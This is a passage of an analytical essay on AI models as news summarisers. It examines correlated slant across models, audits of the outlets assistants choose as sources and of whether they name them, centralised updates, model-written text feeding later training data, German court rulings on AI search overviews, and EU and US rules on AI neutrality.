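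Models might also do less harm than editors even if they are more alike. A partisan newspaper may slant a story heavily, while a model trained to avoid sounding conservative or liberal may slant it only a little. Suppose that slant has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 among newsrooms, and a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.8 among models. With many of each, the standard deviation of the average slant is 0.55 for the newsrooms and 0.45 for the models. Comparisons between large groups should therefore use the variance multiplied by the correlation (v × r), because the correlation alone can mislead.

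The evidence on how alike models are is mixed. Moderation systems often classify the same sentence differently, and the models Huang and colleagues tested on identical sets of articles differed widely in how much left-leaning text they produced. But the four pretraining datasets Ceron and colleagues studied contained very similar policy stances, and all nine newer models in the follow-up to the Chinese state media study shifted in the same direction between languages.

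Researchers could settle the question by choosing 100 events that ten newsrooms all covered and having ten models summarise each one. Coders who didn't know who wrote each text would score its framing, and the researchers would estimate v and r separately for newsrooms and models. Using the same events for both groups avoids the need for an agreed neutral version, because an event whose facts favour one side should raise the correlation in both. The models should first find their own sources, to show how similar their combined choices of sources and framing are. They should then repeat the task with each model given an article from a different newsroom, to show whether their summaries keep the newsrooms' differences.

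Human coders would need 500 hours to code the study's 3,000 texts (1,000 from newsrooms and 2,000 from models) at ten minutes each. An LLM judge would be cheaper, but it might classify a slant that all the models share as neutral, and the study needs to measure that shared slant.

### Assistants draw on fewer outlets

A model with web search selects sources before it summarises the news, and Minici and colleagues audited that selection. For seven days in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, and compared the lists with Google News. The models returned only titles and links, so the audit covers which outlets they chose and not how they would summarise the articles.

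| System | Outlets per topic | Lean of outlets compared with Google News |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 (could be chance) | Slightly further left |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | Further right |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | Further right |

The findings held when the researchers adjusted for the number of links, so shorter lists don't fully explain the models' narrower choice of outlets. However, GPT-4o mini's outlets were more factual than those of Google News by one reliability rating, and all three models' outlets were more factual by another, which was based on the judgments of Wikipedia's editors.

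The differences in lean between models are somewhat reassuring, because leans in different directions partly cancel out. Each lean is measured relative to Google News, which isn't a neutral baseline. All three models gave the New York Times and the Guardian less prominence than Google News did, and that alone could move a list to the right.

Minici and colleagues also described the user in the prompt as rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left- or right-wing. None of the 16 combinations changed the results significantly. Left-wing and right-wing users got much the same outlets, whereas people often worry that algorithms will show everybody the news they already agree with. This exposes both groups to sources they might not have chosen, but it also removes one way the slant of their news could have differed.

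Repeated requests to GPT-4o mini also returned nearly the same articles. The median overlap between two runs was 0.8 (links in both lists divided by distinct links across the two), or about nine shared links for two lists of ten. This suggests that 1,000 people who ask one model about a topic get something closer to one selection of articles than to 1,000. The overlap isn't an estimate of r, because two summaries of the same articles can still differ in framing.

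These were small or mid-range models even in 2025, and newer ones may search more widely. The researchers' method would be easy to repeat.

### Readers stop seeing whose story it is

A regular reader of the Ledger probably knows that it opposes taxes and makes some allowance for that. Someone reading a summary that doesn't name the Ledger has no reason to. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) measured how often models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI fail to name the source when they draw on Canadian journalism.

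With web search turned off, the researchers gave the models brief descriptions of 2,267 news stories and asked what the models knew about them. For stories from before the end of a model's training data, 74 percent of the answers showed at least some knowledge of the event, and 92 percent of those answers named no source. The lack of sources is partly excusable, because a model that has learned about an event from dozens of articles usually has no record of which one supplied a detail, and could easily name the wrong one if it guessed.

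The results with web search are more telling because the model has access to the sources. Bridgman and Owen asked questions about 140 articles from February 2026. Of the answers, 52 percent linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. The share that named one ranged from 2 percent for Gemini to 54 percent for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for sources directly, it rose to between 74 percent for Grok and 97 percent for Claude. They conclude that the gap between linking and naming is a design choice, and the size of the increase supports this conclusion.

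The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the apps most people use. Claude helped with the research and was also one of its subjects. An answer that named an American outlet would also have counted as naming no Canadian source. None of these problems is likely to explain a rise from 28 percent to at least 74 percent.

A sentence can name an outlet without attributing the framing to it. "Eastmere property owners escape a tax rise, the Ledger reports" still treats the escape as a fact. But the name helps readers who know the paper judge the wording, while a link helps only those who check where it leads.

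Hiding the source could also help, because some people dismiss accurate reports from papers they dislike. A conservative who would never open the Courier might learn from an unattributed summary that 1,900 households are losing money. But the same reader also gets the Courier's angle without knowing to be wary of it.

### One company can change every summary

If one of 1,000 editors with equal audiences starts to write "reform" instead of "cut", the change reaches a thousandth of their combined audience. The same change by the company behind a widely used model affects every summary the model writes from that day.

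A tiny change inside the model can change the wording of every affected summary. If the software always picks the most likely word and an update raises the probability of "reform" from 49 to 51 percent, the word will go from appearing in none of those summaries to appearing in all of them. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and a test that compares probabilities might not flag it.

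Competition between companies helps, but only as far as their models differ. Let r₁ be the correlation between summaries from the same model, r₂ the correlation between summaries from different models, and H the sum of the squared market shares. With a very large number of summaries, the variance of the average is

v × (r₂ + (r₁ − r₂) × H)

If r₁ = 0.9, r₂ = 0.3 and v = 1, a single model gives H = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.95. Four models with equal market shares lower the standard deviation to 0.67. If one of the four has 70 percent of the market and the others have 10 percent each, it is 0.78. Even with a very large number of small competitors, it would not fall below 0.55, because the models have some of their slant in common.

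Someone can also change a model's framing deliberately. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The change was easy to spot because the topic was out of place. An instruction to put the cost to taxpayers first in every summary about welfare would be much harder to notice.

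Central control also lets a company correct mistakes quickly. In a German case about a false search overview of a publisher, Google told the court that the text no longer appeared after an update, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. If 1,000 newspapers had printed the false text, the publisher would have had to ask each of them for a correction.

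### Officials who read only the summary

The slants of different summaries cannot average out when the person making a decision receives only one summary. Governments now use language models to summarize and classify text for decisions. A team in the UK government built a tool called Consult, which groups written responses to public consultations into themes. It was first used live in 2025, on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures that drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials checked and refined the list of themes before the tool sorted responses into them.

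That check is valuable because the list of themes is a frame inventory. If Eastmere consulted on its rent subsidy, and the list had themes for "cost to taxpayers" and "fairness" but none for "risk of homelessness", the model might file the tenants' main argument under "fairness". Every response would still have a label, so the councillors could not tell that anything was missing. Officials could guard against this by reading a random sample of responses before they see the model's themes, and by publishing the list so that respondents can object to it.

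A US case had far less protection of this kind. According to press reports based on court filings, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT in 2025 to label humanities grants by whether they related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the government cancelled a large number of grants. A history of the campaign for women's votes qualifies under a broad reading of "related" but not under a narrow one. A model that applies one reading to every grant will look consistent, but that doesn't show the reading is reasonable. An applicant who might have persuaded one of several human reviewers has no second chance if the same model labels every grant.

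### A reason to write for models

An opinion article in a newspaper with 50,000 readers can influence at most 50,000 people. A web page that an assistant uses to answer a common question can influence everyone who asks, including people who would never visit the page. Anyone with a message to spread therefore gains more from text that models are trained on or retrieve in a search. The work by Waight and colleagues suggests that Chinese state media have influenced training data in this way, though not necessarily on purpose.

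Minici and colleagues found patterns that could encourage deliberate attempts to influence model output. Claude gave more prominence than Google News to official and campaigning sites, including those of the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union, and Gemini gave extra prominence to Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency. The researchers interpret Claude's results as a preference for primary sources over reporters' accounts. That preference is sensible for a council's budget figures, but when the subject is the reasons behind a vote, it lets the council supply its own framing with no journalist in between.

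Commercial ties may matter as well. In the audit, outlets with publicly known OpenAI partnerships ranked higher and took up more of the list in GPT-4o mini's results than in the other systems' results. A partnership may give OpenAI's search tool access to articles that other publishers block, so OpenAI need not have favoured its partners on purpose. Either explanation would have the same effect on a publisher's incentives.

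Paywalls add to the problem. Bridgman and Owen found that models covered the content of paywalled articles almost as often as that of free articles (64 percent versus 70 percent), usually because they could find the same story free elsewhere. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has reasons to keep its text away from models, while a ministry, company or campaign group wants models to use its text and can afford to give it away. If careful reporting becomes harder for models to reach while advocacy stays free, the mix of framing in their sources will change even if the models stay the same.

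None of this is entirely new. Publishers have long written headlines to suit search engines, and press officers have long written releases that busy reporters can copy. Model developers can filter out obvious propaganda, but filtering works badly against text that is one-sided but accurate, because nothing in it is false.

### Model text in the next training set

Text that models write ends up on the web, and developers train later models on text from the web. News organisations including Politico, the Guardian and Business Insider have been exploring the use of language models, and Minici and colleagues warn that this could narrow the range of sources further.

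The earlier example of a corpus in which 70 percent of writers use "reform" and 30 percent use "cut" shows how feedback would work. A model that always picks the most likely word writes "reform" every time. If 30 percent of the next corpus comes from that model and the rest from people whose habits haven't changed, the share of "reform" becomes

0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79

The next model also writes "reform" every time, so the word's share stays at 79 percent unless human writers start to use it more often too. If they pick up the 79 percent split from what they read, the share rises to 85 percent in the next round and 90 percent in the one after, and "cut" gradually disappears.

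In a more general version, each new model adds a slant of d to the average slant of its training text, human text has no slant on average, and a share s of the training text comes from the previous model. The models' slant then settles at d / (1 − s), which is 1.4 times d when 30 percent of the text comes from the previous model and ten times d when 90 percent does. This feedback is a modest problem as long as people write most of the training text, but it would become serious if they stopped.

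The direction of this feedback depends on what models do to framing. If they mostly tone it down, each generation of text will contain fewer loaded words, and a future model may be worse at describing a benefit cut the way people angry about it would. Feedback could also make different companies' models more alike, because each company trains on a web that contains the others' output. Nobody has yet traced a particular framing from one model's summaries into a later model's training data and then into that model's output, so the strength of the effect is a guess. Developers can limit it by filtering out model-written text, but an article that a person drafted and a model polished is hard to classify.

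### Who answers for a summary

When a newspaper prints a false claim, the person it harms can sue the newspaper. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected Google's argument that its search overviews are different because they only present what other websites have published.

The case began when people searched for a Munich publisher and accepted Google's suggestion to add the German word for "scam". The AI overview opened with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to other companies based on a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

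German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after somebody has told it about an obvious violation. The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating overviews differently. Google's system had written the text in its own words and structure, and had included claims that none of the linked pages made. The judges also reasoned that search engines need protection because nobody could use the internet without them, but people can manage without overviews. They accepted that readers could check the links, but found that a self-contained answer gives them no reason to. Google's position would also have left a gap, because the publisher couldn't have sued the linked websites over a claim they had never made.

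That last argument is the most persuasive, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a false statement seen by everyone who ran the search. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, supports the ruling and expects its principle to apply to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. He connects it with decisions by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may hear an appeal in the Hamm case.

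Google did better in a Berlin regional court, which on 1 June 2026 considered overviews that named a company's perfumes and pointed to cheaper imitations. The judges treated the overviews as a search format rather than Google's own advertising, partly because every statement had a supporting link. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents the Berlin and Munich rulings as contradictory. *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that they may be compatible, since the Berlin case was about trademarks and its overviews stayed close to their sources. The second reading seems better, because the Munich judges relied heavily on the fact that the overviews in their case made claims that appeared in no source.

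Neither ruling does much about framing. "Eastmere property owners escape a tax rise" contains no false fact. The Munich court repeated the general rule that people must usually put up with true statements, even harmful ones. It also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw "between the lines". An implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and the text forces it on the reader. The judges did give a model-generated opinion less weight than a person's, because it comes from an algorithm rather than a conviction. That might help someone insulted by a summary, but it would not help with a slanted account of a council vote, because such an account does not insult anyone.

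Together, the rulings could encourage carried-over framing. A company lowers its risk if its summaries add nothing to their sources and link every sentence to a source. A summary that repeats the Ledger's "escape" with a link to the Ledger meets that standard, while one that compares the Ledger's angle with the Courier's adds a judgment found in neither source.

### What EU law reaches

The Munich judges also found little help in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies. The AI Act, where it applies at all, would have let the publisher complain to a market regulator but did not give it a claim against Google. The liability protections in the Digital Services Act didn't cover Google's own statements.

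EU law arguably fails to address framing, because its remedies mostly start from an identifiable wrong, such as a false claim, illegal content or discrimination against a protected group. A summary that puts taxpayers first is none of these. Any harm would come from millions of lawful summaries that favour the same side, and no single reader or council would have a case to bring.

Defenders of the existing rules can reply that those rules don't depend only on individual cases. The Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to assess risks to civic discourse and elections, and Minici and colleagues read the AI Act's provisions on systemic risk as covering the manipulation of public opinion. Those duties rightly address a system's total effect. But a regulator would need to decide how much shared slant is too much and find a way to measure it. A company could dispute any figure,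 because there is no agreed neutral version. A duty to publish audits of source selection and attribution would be easier to enforce, because counting outlets and names doesn't require a definition of neutrality.

### US rules on ideological neutrality

The US government has tried to define neutrality, though only for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, then told agencies how to apply the order and set out two principles for contracts. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should be accurate, be objective, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that the model should be nonpartisan, and that developers shall not "intentionally encode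 partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" excludes most of the framing that research has found. If a model uses "reform" more often because its training text did, nobody intended that judgment. The exception for judgments that users can see is sensible, because it permits a one-sided rewrite on request and encourages disclosure. Agencies may also ask vendors for their system prompts, the results of bias tests on pairs of political prompts, and features that make a model cite its sources. These are optional, but they would help agencies find unintended framing as well.

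Agencies including the Department of Energy (2026) have issued guidance to put the memo into practice. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, had more trouble writing the principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma". The June draft dropped the example but kept the principles (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Large technology companies still objected to parts of the June draft, including the principles (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

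The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy, remain objective and acknowledge uncertainty. They have seven days to report a change that makes its outputs materially more biased. The government may run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of a model at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause covers document and productivity tools with language model features, which would include many summarising tools. A formal rulemaking will follow. Vought's memo, until it lapses, still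 requires agencies to address both principles in new contracts, so the neutrality principle remains part of federal buying.

Supporters have a reasonable case, because officials who rely on a model's summaries should know whether it favours one side, and a large buyer can demand information that the public can't get. The duty to report changes also responds directly to central control, since the government would learn when an update had altered everything its staff read.

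EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners objected to the draft because it left "ideological neutrality" undefined while letting the government write its own tests. They warned that an administration could use such tests to push developers towards its own politics. The final clause drops "ideological neutrality", but "unsolicited ideological content" is no easier to define, and the government still chooses the tests. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work. Publishing the tests and results would let outsiders check whether summaries that keep a left-leaning source's framing fail as often as summaries that keep a right-leaning source's.

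A common test has another drawback, whichever party writes it. Companies that want federal contracts will adjust their models to pass it, and many will sell the same models to the public. Each model may become less slanted, but the models will probably also become more alike. If the test raised the correlation between them from 0.5 to 0.8, it would have to reduce each model's typical slant by more than a fifth before the average slant shrank.
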